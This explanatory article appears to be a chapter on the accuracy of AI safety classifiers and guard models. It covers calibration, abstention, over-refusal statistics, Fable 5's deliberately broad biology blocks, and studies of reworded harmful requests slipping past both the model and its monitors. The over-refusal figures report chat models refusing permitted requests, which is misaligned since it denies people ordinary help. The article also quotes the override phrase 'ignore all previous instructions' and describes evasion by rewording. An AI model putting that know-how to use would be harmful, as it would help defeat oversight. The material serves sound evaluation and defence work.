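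*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to be robust to paraphrase. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models on the BeaverTails dataset by 35–40%, but the error was still about 23–29%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* achieved a larger relative reduction, from 4.3% to 1.5%, by scaling a guard model's outputs with a single temperature. That model, which gives its verdict without reasoning, was already well calibrated.

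A classifier can be poorly calibrated on new data because the base rate has changed. LLaDA-Guard, for example, converts its score into a probability on the assumption that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. A score of 99% then means the odds that a text is harmful are 99 to 1. Among the million requests, where harmless ones outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, the odds are 99 to 999, or a probability of 9%. An operator who knows both base rates can correct for this, as long as the harmful and harmless texts each resemble those in the original data. However, *Safety Reconstructed* points out that the real base rate is often unknown.

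Guo and colleagues found the same problem in Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities. They tested it on benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, including deception and unsupported claims. ECE was 4.7% on the pooled results, but the median within a single benchmark was 16.8%. A perfectly calibrated model would show 7.4% on samples of that size. Jev's average probability differed from the actual failure rate in a benchmark by a median of 12.5 percentage points. It was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors largely cancelled out in the pooled data.

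A standard method that estimates the new base rate without labels lowered Jev's F1. Choosing the threshold on ten labelled examples raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793, but on benchmarks with validated labels it lowered F1 by 0.025. Ten labels would help even less when harm is rare, because ten random requests from the million would almost certainly all be harmless.

The content of the texts can change too. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard model's verdict was right, testing on each of 13 datasets in turn after training on the other 12. The predictions still ranked verdicts fairly well on unfamiliar data, with an AUROC of up to 0.78, but they were poorly calibrated, and even the best had an ECE of about 21%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise operators to choose a threshold by measuring error rates directly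 instead of trusting the predicted probabilities.

Results from image recognition suggest how large such errors can become. *Expectation Consistency Loss*, a 2026 paper on calibration under changed inputs, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) above 55% for ImageNet-trained classifiers tested on sketches. The paper's correction method often reduced the ECE to below 15%, but that experiment did not include text classifiers.

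### Abstaining on uncertain cases

A classifier for hate or unfaithful text can also abstain when it is uncertain. IBM tried this after users of its internal laboratory reported that the implicit-hate detector often flagged innocuous text. An early version of the detector had a false-positive rate of 85% on about 5,000 harmless texts from a newsgroup collection.

Achintalwar and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 22% on the newsgroup texts at a threshold of 0.7. Averaging the probabilities of five detectors, each trained from a different random start, reduced the rate to 10% at the same threshold and lowered ECE from 0.11 to 0.04. Adding harmless newsgroup texts to the training data reduced the rate to 5%, though the team warns that the detector may just have adapted to that collection.

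To let the detector abstain, the team used conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single verdict with a set of plausible labels. A simple version works as follows:

1. The developer sets aside labelled texts that the detector has not seen in training. IBM had about 4,000.
2. For each text, the developer calculates how badly the correct label fits the detector's output, for example as 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to that label.
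3. The developer finds the cutoff that 90% of these misfit values do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new text, every label with a misfit of at most 0.7 goes into the prediction set. A label therefore needs a probability of at least 30%.
5. If the set contains one label, that label is the verdict. If it contains both, the detector abstains.

A text with a 95% probability of hate gets the set {hate}, and the detector flags it. A text with a 60% probability gets {hate, not hate}, and the detector abstains. IBM used a more complex misfit score that tends to produce larger sets for difficult texts.

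If new texts come from the same population as the ones set aside, the set will contain the correct label about 90% of the time, even if the detector's probabilities are badly calibrated. IBM measured 90.4%. The detector's verdicts are right less often than this, because a set with both labels always contains the correct one and all the errors fall on the texts the detector decides. IBM's detector abstained on 38% of texts and was right on 85% of the rest, compared with 77% when it had to decide every case.

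On the decided cases, F1 rose by three points, from 0.67 to 0.70. Precision rose from 0.66 to 0.74, while recall fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66. Part of the improvement comes from leaving out the hardest texts, and the operator still has to do something with them. IBM's rounded figures imply that about half of all the hateful texts were among the abstentions. They also allow a rough estimate of what happens if the operator lets all the undecided texts through or blocks them all:

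| Treatment of uncertain texts | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector decides every case | 68% | 18% |
| Let them through | about 31% | about 6% |
| Block them | about 84% | about 36% |

Letting the uncertain texts through has the same effect as raising the threshold, and blocking them has the same effect as lowering it. Abstention reduces both errors only if a person or a better classifier decides the uncertain cases. At IBM's rate, a service would have to review 380,000 of every million requests. Other systems abstain even more often. When Faulkner and colleagues limited errors to 10% of accepted verdicts, they could keep only 24–36% of all verdicts, depending on the guard model. Guo and colleagues raised Jev's median accuracy from 79.3% to 93.3% by keeping only the more confident half of its decisions.

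The 90% guarantee is also an average over all texts, so the error rate can be much higher for rare harms. In IBM's test, the prediction set left out the correct label for roughly 16% of hateful texts and 6% of harmless ones. Among the million requests, a classifier that always returned {harmless} would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every harmful request. A developer can prevent this by calculating a separate cutoff for each label, but needs enough harmful examples to do so.

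IBM measured the gain on the original hate-speech dataset, not on the texts its users had complained about. The guarantee doesn't cover texts that differ from the ones set aside, and an overconfident detector can return {hate} for an innocuous message instead of abstaining. Achintalwar and colleagues plan to add methods that detect when incoming text no longer resembles the training data.

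## Why harmless text gets flagged

IBM's users complained that the implicit-hate detector flagged innocuous messages, and letting it abstain on uncertain cases did not address why it flagged them. A classifier may flag harmless text because it has learned to react to words that often accompany harm, because the text is unlike anything in its training data, or because the developer has deliberately set broad rules that cover many harmless requests. Better training examples may help a classifier that misreads a word, but they can't help when the developer's rules require it to block a harmless request.

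### Words that often accompany harm

A classifier learns which features of a text predict its label in the training data, and a single word can predict it very well. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker inserts text into a model's input to override its instructions. Many of these attacks contain the word "ignore", as in "ignore all previous instructions". Suppose a training set has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, and the word appears in 400 of the attacks and 4 of the harmless texts. A classifier that flags every text containing "ignore" will be right about 400 of those 404 texts, or 99%, so training hardly penalizes it for disregarding the rest of the sentence.

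The shortcut does far worse in actual use, where attacks are rare. On a programmers' forum where one message in a thousand is an attack and perhaps 2% of the harmless ones contain "ignore", it would produce about 50 false positives for every correct flag.

*InjecGuard* (2024) found this shortcut in real classifiers. ProtectAIv2, then among the best detectors of prompt injection, and Meta's Prompt-Guard both flagged a harmless sentence that contained "ignore". ProtectAIv2's attention, the weight the model gives to each word as it processes a text, was concentrated on that word. Attention is only suggestive evidence of what caused a verdict. A more direct check is to replace the word and run the classifier again. If it flags "How do I kill a Python process?" but not "How do I stop a Python process?", "kill" is responsible.

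Researchers first built tests of this problem for chat models that refuse harmless requests. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones of similar structure. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) contains harmless prompts that resemble dangerous requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available chat models on both. On OR-Bench, individual models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts.

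Across models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had practically no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of complying with harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% and complied with 0.16%. Catching more harm brings some false positives, but Airavata's many false positives came with little extra protection.

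Guard models have the same weakness. WildGuard let through only 77% of harmless prompts with alarming words. Some newer guard models do better. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes Arbiter, which reasons through two competing hypotheses about a prompt before classifying it. On XSTest, Arbiter had a false-positive rate of 4.80% and an F1 of 95.57%. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, which does this reasoning internally without writing it out, and reports a lower false-positive rate than Arbiter's on the same test.

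A good result on XSTest may not carry over to other harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, a collection made up mostly of jailbreaks, LR-Guard flagged 9.05% of the harmless prompts. Its precision was 99.03%, but the published figures imply that harmful prompts outnumbered harmless ones by about ten to one. With equal numbers of each, precision would have been about 91%.

*InjecGuard* also introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words typical of injection attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* tested guard models on 113 prompts at each trigger-word count. IBM's Granite model flagged 2 of the prompts with one trigger word (1.77%) and 12 of those with three (10.62%). Between the same two groups, false positives rose from none to four for Qwen3Guard and from none to three for Llama Guard 4. These numbers are small and the prompts differ between groups, but the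 pattern is consistent with each trigger word raising the score. Qwen3Guard's four false positives had an average confidence of 78%, so a slightly higher threshold would not have removed them all.

LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the NotInject prompts. NotInject contains no harmful prompts, so a classifier that never flagged anything would also get a perfect result. ShieldGemma's result may therefore not show that it can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones, because its 2B version also gave most unsafe answers a score below 0.5 in the test described earlier. XSTest includes harmful prompts that resemble its harmless ones, so a classifier that flagged nothing would get those wrong.

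### Identity terms and dialect

The names of groups can also cause harmless text to be flagged. People who insult a group usually name it, so words like "Jewish" or "gay" may be more common in training texts labelled toxic than in harmless ones. Hasan and Biswas cite earlier research in which toxicity classifiers had learned this association and disproportionately flagged harmless texts about protected groups.

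They found something similar when they audited chat models. On ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. Such refusals can affect the people the safeguard was meant to protect. In one case, the older Llama-3-8B refused to answer someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

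Dialect is harder to test for because no single word identifies it. Sap and colleagues found bias among annotators, and *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of bias in reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. On paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, the reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for the African American Language texts and often scored the mainstream version higher.

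*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the filters developers use to clean pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns, remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language. A guard model built on such a language model may therefore have seen too little harmless text in the dialect. The paper also cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when a prompt stated their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. A developer who tests a classifier using only the names of groups could easily miss such a bias.

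This evidence is indirect because it comes from reward models and chat models, not safety classifiers. An operator could test a guard model directly by having speakers of the dialect write their own versions of several hundred harmless messages, then comparing the false-positive rates on the originals and the new versions.

### Text unlike the training examples

A classifier can also flag text that contains no alarming words but is unusual compared with its training data. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page about classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists several harmless patterns that can trigger these classifiers. They include Base64, which represents arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the long hexadecimal codes that the program Git assigns to each saved change in software. Long system prompts, the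 standing instructions that an operator gives a model, can also trigger the classifiers if they contain complicated conditions.

A weapons classifier understandably reacts to encoded text, since attackers encode their requests to get them past filters. But programmers also routinely paste encoded text into chatbots. If most of the encoded text in the training data came from jailbreaks, the classifier would have had little chance to learn that a Git hash is harmless. Anthropic advises users to explain why the encoded text is there and to simplify their instructions. This may get an individual request through, but users still have to work around the classifier's mistakes, and attackers can write explanations too.

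A classifier can flag text that the user didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. In June 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, The Register) reported that the model was refusing prompts as harmless as a greeting. Something else in the conversation may have triggered the classifier in some of these cases, though that is a guess. A user can check by sending the same message in a new conversation without files or memory.

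Long tasks multiply the chances of a false positive. A coding agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one job. If the false-positive rate is f for each call and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in n calls is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A false-positive rate that seems negligible for single questions can be a serious nuisance to programmers, whose sessions can involve many calls. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 200 calls is 18%. Real errors are not independent, because the text that caused a flag usually stays in the conversation. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable 5 after a block may be blocked again for this reason.

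Programmers were the main group to complain about Claude Opus 4.7's safeguards in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Register, counts more than 30 complaints that month on the GitHub page of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users described blocks on ordinary software development, structural biology, teaching material about cybersecurity and prompts in Russian. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, one user reported a block for changing a setting from true to false. In another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply apparently from Cursor's staff said that the filters were noticeably stricter than those of Opus 4.6 and produced many false positives on legitimate code.

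Thirty complaints can't be used to estimate the false-positive rate, since hardly anyone reports a request that went through. They also don't show whether unfamiliar text or stricter rules caused the blocks. The prompts in Russian suggest unfamiliar text, and the remark about Opus 4.6 stricter rules.

### Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards

The cause is much clearer for Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic has said it deliberately made the classifier too broad. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When the classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

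Anthropic found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Dangerous biology is also hard to tell from useful biology. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

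*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a May 2026 case in which a user affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifiers flagged the request, and after Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs. The public account of the case comes from Anthropic. Because a grant application is not alarming in itself, a narrow classifier might let a more carefully worded version through.

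Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. It chose to accept many false positives instead, because misuse could be catastrophic. This decision applies the cost rule from the previous section to an extreme case.

Another reason for the wide margin was that users can see when a fallback happens, so an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through. A wide margin makes this harder because small changes in wording still leave the request inside the blocked area. Anthropic explained in a statement quoted on Willison's blog (2026) that visible safeguards must be robust for this reason, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The company had tried hidden safeguards in Fable 5 and apologized, saying that users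 should know which safeguards were in place.

The safeguards frustrated some users, as Anthropic had warned at launch. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints from early July by users who had asked about caterpillar metamorphosis, mitochondria and the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The notice they received described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026) adds that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

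### How often Fable 5 blocked ordinary biology

Around the time of the launch, the self-published *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tried to measure how common these blocks were, which screenshots can't show. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models, to both Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

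The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. Fable 5 answered all 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security, so the testing software itself was evidently not triggering the classifier.

The write-up names no author, and the test covers a single moment, while Anthropic can change the classifier at any time. The overall figure of 36% also depends on the mix of subjects and would not apply to ordinary traffic. With only 15 questions per subject, the rates for individual subjects are rough. Even 15 blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 80%. The write-up emphasizes that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but only four of the 30 questions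 in the two subjects got through. If the classifier treated both subjects alike, all four would fall in the same subject about 10% of the time by chance. The test does support the more modest conclusion that the classifier was blocking a great deal of textbook biology at that moment, which agrees with Anthropic's own account.

Whether the block on the giraffe question was an error depends on whether the standard is the classifier's scope or the harm in the request. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope. If the scope at launch was nearly all of biology, the block was not a false positive by this definition, even though the question was harmless. Anthropic also uses "false positive" to mean a block on a harmless request, when it writes that it expected many of them from users with biology questions.

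The same ambiguity affects later figures. Anthropic says on its Fable 5 help page that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but that a large fraction of questions in virology, toxicology and drug design still lead to a fallback. If the company counts those fallbacks as correct, a toxicologist asking harmless questions could trigger the classifier every day without raising the published rate.

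### The August update and later changes

Anthropic updated the biology classifier on August 6, 2026. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the list of rules that separates allowed content from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. It was meant to let through far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

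Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but the post gives no figure for misses. The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't measure them either. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, 10 of which involved truly dangerous requests. If the new one flags 1,490 harmless requests and all 10 dangerous ones, fallbacks drop to 1,500, a reduction of 85%. If it misses half of the dangerous ones, fallbacks drop to 1,495, and the reduction still rounds to 85%. Readers could tell these cases apart only if Anthropic published the recall of both classifiers on the same harmful requests, including jailbreaks.

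It also isn't clear how much of the improvement came from a better classifier. Anthropic says the new one better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones, which would reduce false positives without necessarily adding misses. But Anthropic also moved the boundary, so requests that used to fall inside the safety margin now get through. The company expects the remaining margin to keep producing false positives on very low-risk requests.

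Fable 5.1 followed in September. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports 85% fewer false positives on medical questions, but the comparison is with Fable 5's original safeguards, so this is probably the August improvement again. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It attributes part of the reduction to a rule change that lets users have Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them.

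Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If Fable 5.1 started from the August level and the two tests are comparable, biology blocks have fallen to about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6), though Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but Help Net Security's report gives no miss rate either.

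### Hard negatives, more harmless data and new rules

The obvious remedy for a classifier that relies on keywords is to add hard negatives, which are harmless training examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones. In the invented training set, 400 of the 404 texts with "ignore" were attacks. If the developer adds 396 harmless texts that contain the word, only half the texts with "ignore" are attacks, and the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. Collecting harmless texts at random would be slower, because only 0.4% of them contain the word and the developer would need about 99,000 to find 396.

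*CAPTURE* (2025) used this remedy against prompt injection. It took trigger words from NotInject and had GPT-4o write harmless prompts around them, 339 for training and 171 for validation and testing. It then trained separate small guard models for conversations about Python, films and stocks. The training and test prompts take their trigger words from the same source, so a good test score doesn't show how the guards would handle other alarming words. Hard negatives can also make a classifier miss more harmful text, so a developer should measure recall before and after adding them.

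For unfamiliar text, adding more ordinary harmless data to the training set works better than writing hard negatives, because the developer doesn't have to guess in advance what the classifier will wrongly flag. Few people would have thought to write hard negatives about Git codes, but a random sample of programmers' conversations would contain many such codes. The data has to come from the setting where the classifier will be used. The newsgroup texts that IBM added to its training data may have done little to help its classifier with users' messages. Samples of dialect also need labels from people who know the dialect, or the classifier may just learn the annotators' prejudice from more examples.

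Neither kind of data would have helped much with Fable 5 at launch. The original rules would have labelled the giraffe question as something to block, and training on more examples like it would have made the classifier block such questions more consistently. Anthropic had to change the rules before new training data could help. The reductions it reports are large, but the figures are its own, and without miss rates outsiders can't tell how the changes affected security. New rules also help only the people whose requests they allow. Fable 5.2 may still send a pharmacologist's harmless question about a toxin to Opus 5, however well Anthropic trains the classifier, unless the company narrows the rule or gives her verified access to Mythos.

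## Why harmful text gets missed

Users complain about false positives, but someone who got a harmful answer out of a chatbot has little reason to report it. So to find out how much harmful text a classifier misses, an operator has to search the texts it let through.

In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier flagged 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and left 989,110 requests unflagged, including the other 100 harmful ones. Suppose the operator draws 3,000 of the unflagged requests at random and has people read them. On average, the sample will contain 3,000 × 100/989,110, or about 0.3, harmful requests, and the readers will find none about three times in four.

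Finding none proves very little. If a share q of the unflagged requests are misses, the chance of drawing 3,000 without a single miss is

(1 − q)^3,000

This is 5% when q is about 0.1%, or almost 1,000 misses. The operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the classifier missed no more than about 1,000 harmful requests, so its recall could be anywhere from 48% to 100%. To find even ten misses, people would have to read about 99,000 requests.

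### Sampling by score

A partial remedy is to read more of the texts that the classifier nearly flagged. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged requests scored just below the threshold, and 80 of the 100 misses are among them. If people read 2,000 of these requests, they will find about eight misses. They read one in ten, so they multiply by ten and correctly estimate about 80 misses in the group.

The operator has to cover the remaining 969,110 requests with the other 1,000 readings, and will almost certainly find no misses. By the same calculation as before, that result is compatible with up to about 2,900 misses. The operator now has a good estimate of the misses near the threshold but knows less than before about the ones with low scores.

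Sampling texts by classifier score works well for estimating recall if harmful texts rarely get low scores. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this method on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes from interviews with firms. Most of the paragraphs about wages scored above 0.9. Drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, instead of at random, reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, while the average estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true recall.

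*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used Jev to search police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. It sampled heavily between scores of 0.30 and 0.95 but drew only 25 reports from below 0.30. Even if all 25 were true negatives, up to 11% of the reports in that region could be misses. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that no sampling plan fully solves this problem, because the ideal plan would draw mostly the classifier's errors, and the operator would need to know the correct labels in advance to find them.

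### Requests that the model would answer

Developers usually avoid this search by measuring recall on a benchmark of requests already labelled harmful. The benchmark counts every miss equally, but a miss does little damage if the model behind the classifier refuses the request anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measures recall separately on the requests a model answered and the ones it refused.

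Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model reword each one twice without changing its intent. Two human annotators compared the versions of 100 requests. One judged that the intent was the same in 97% of them, and the other in all of them. Karne then sent every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted a version as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 requests in one wording but only 12 in another. It refused 344 requests in the second wording but answered them in a different one. For 297 of these (86%), two automated graders agreed that at least one of the answers was harmful.

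Karne tested four guard models and three probes. One probe, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations of known harmful and harmless prompts. Each classifier used a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. The table gives the results for the wording that Gemma answered most often. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past the classifier in a wording that Gemma answered.

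| Classifier | AUROC | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Ratio | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
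| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

Every classifier caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. Even the best, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344. Its scores are so close to 1 that some verdicts at this threshold depend on rounding noise. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

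The model might answer milder requests, which a classifier would also be less likely to flag. Karne checked this by splitting the requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guard models pooled, the ratio was above 1 in every category (1.13 to 1.88). Severity can still vary within a category, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The result also held for a second model, Qwen3-32B, although gpt-oss-safeguard's ratio there was only 1.0 for the most-answered wording.

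Flagging a request that the model refuses can still be useful, because it can draw attention to a user who keeps trying. But if an operator relies on the classifier to stop harmful requests the model doesn't refuse, recall on a whole benchmark overstates the protection it adds, because it also counts requests the model would have refused anyway.

### Why AUROC hid the gap

Most of the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.85 or more. AUROC measures how often a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, so a harmful request can raise it without reaching the threshold for being flagged. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attention probe flagged 45% of the requests in the wording that was answered most often, although its AUROC was 0.92. The requests it missed must have scored higher than about 86% of the harmless prompts on average, but a request had to score higher than 99% of them to be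 flagged.

AUROC also pools requests the model answered with requests it refused. An operator choosing by AUROC would prefer the attention probe to gpt-oss-safeguard, even though gpt-oss-safeguard caught two and a half times as many of the answered requests.

Lowering the threshold reduced the misses but didn't remove the gap. At a false-positive rate of 10%, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, but few services could block a tenth of their harmless traffic. Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. The figures also depend on which harmless prompts Karne used to set the threshold. With a second collection of real conversations, Qwen3Guard's misses rose from 245 to 330 and WildGuard's from 177 to 258.

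### Why a second classifier helped little

Adding a second classifier helps only if it catches requests that the first one misses. Karne tested all 21 pairs of classifiers, flagging a request if either classifier did. With each classifier's threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of the harmless prompts, and at that false-positive rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 requests.

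When Karne held pairs of classifiers to a combined false-positive rate of 1%, the best pair missed 163, slightly more than the best single classifier. All seven classifiers together missed 184. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, averaging the two scores worked better than the either-or rule and left 133 misses. This was the only pair that beat the best single classifier when scores were averaged.

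Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne's explanation is that the model and the classifiers all treat certain wording as a sign of harm, so wording that gets a request past the model also tends to get it past the classifier.

An experiment on Qwen3Guard supports this. Karne calculated the average difference in activations between two wordings of the same requests and added it to the activations of other requests, leaving their text unchanged. This raised the share of those requests that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect, while a difference calculated from harmless prompts alone raised the share to 96%. The guard model appears to react to wording itself, though Karne describes the experiment as consistent with the explanation rather than proof of it.

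### Retraining the guard model

Karne then tried to remove Qwen3Guard's dependence on wording by training it on 450 of the harmful requests, keeping 197 for testing. Karne reset the threshold for each version so that it flagged 1% of the same 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows recall on the test requests that Gemma answered, the share of harmless XSTest prompts flagged, and average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

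| Training examples | Recall, answered requests | XSTest flagged | Recall, other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3Guard) | 24% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives from OR-Bench | 91% | 8.3% | 44% |
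| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings almost eliminated the misses, but the retrained model flagged 16% of harmless requests in the wording that was answered most often, up from 0.6%. That wording had appeared only in harmful examples, so the model learned to treat the wording itself as harmful. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data reduced these false positives to 1.1% and left recall at 89%.

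The model still flagged about 24 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, compared with one before retraining. Karne then added 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench as hard negatives. This lowered the XSTest false positive rate by only about one percentage point and erased the entire gain on the other test sets. When Karne added the same prompts to the training set that had only the original wordings, recall on answered requests fell to 4%, far below the model's recall before retraining. Some harmful requests share the style of the OR-Bench prompts, and the model apparently learned to treat that style as safe.

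Karne's final version included harmless requests with alarming words, in all three wordings, and penalized the model for changing the scores of harmless examples. These changes halved the false positives on XSTest with almost no loss of recall on answered requests. More generally, each style of wording has to appear in both harmful and harmless examples, or the classifier will judge text by its style rather than its content.

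The gains on the other test sets, from 44% to 52–55%, are probably a better guide to what developers can expect than the jump from 24% to almost 90%. The same language model rewrote the training and test requests, so the retrained classifier may partly have learned to recognize that model's writing patterns. The increase in false positives also varies between guard models. Llama Guard 3 improved from 5% to 90% on answered requests, but its false-positive rate on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 30%, or to 13% with the final training set.

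### Probes compared with text classifiers

In Karne's test, the three probes had lower recall on answered requests than every guard model except Llama Guard 3, even though the probes had access to the protected model's own processing of the request.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, made a broader comparison a month after Karne. They tested 38 versions of activation-based classifiers on 15 open models, using 2,248 reworded prompts, 536 of them harmless. They treated each model's refusals as a classifier's flags. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They then set every other classifier's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

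| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

The word-frequency classifier uses only the words and two-word phrases in a prompt, and the sentence-embedding classifiers use a general-purpose numerical summary of the text. Neither type has access to the protected model. Using activations from the end of the request, Latent Guard ranked prompts less accurately than the word-frequency classifier in all 15 models, and the linear probe did about as well as the sentence-embedding classifiers. On prompts that resembled the training data, every activation-based classifier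 had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so a developer who tested only on those prompts would have seen no problem.

Latent Guard did better when it used the activations just before the reply. It beat the model's own refusal in 12 of the 15 models, by a median of 7 percentage points. But at that stage the activations largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. A classifier that judged only the prompt would rank them the same way whichever model it ran on, but Latent Guard's ranking followed each model's own decision. Such a probe can predict a refusal with little compute, but it can't serve as an independent check because it tends to miss harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer.

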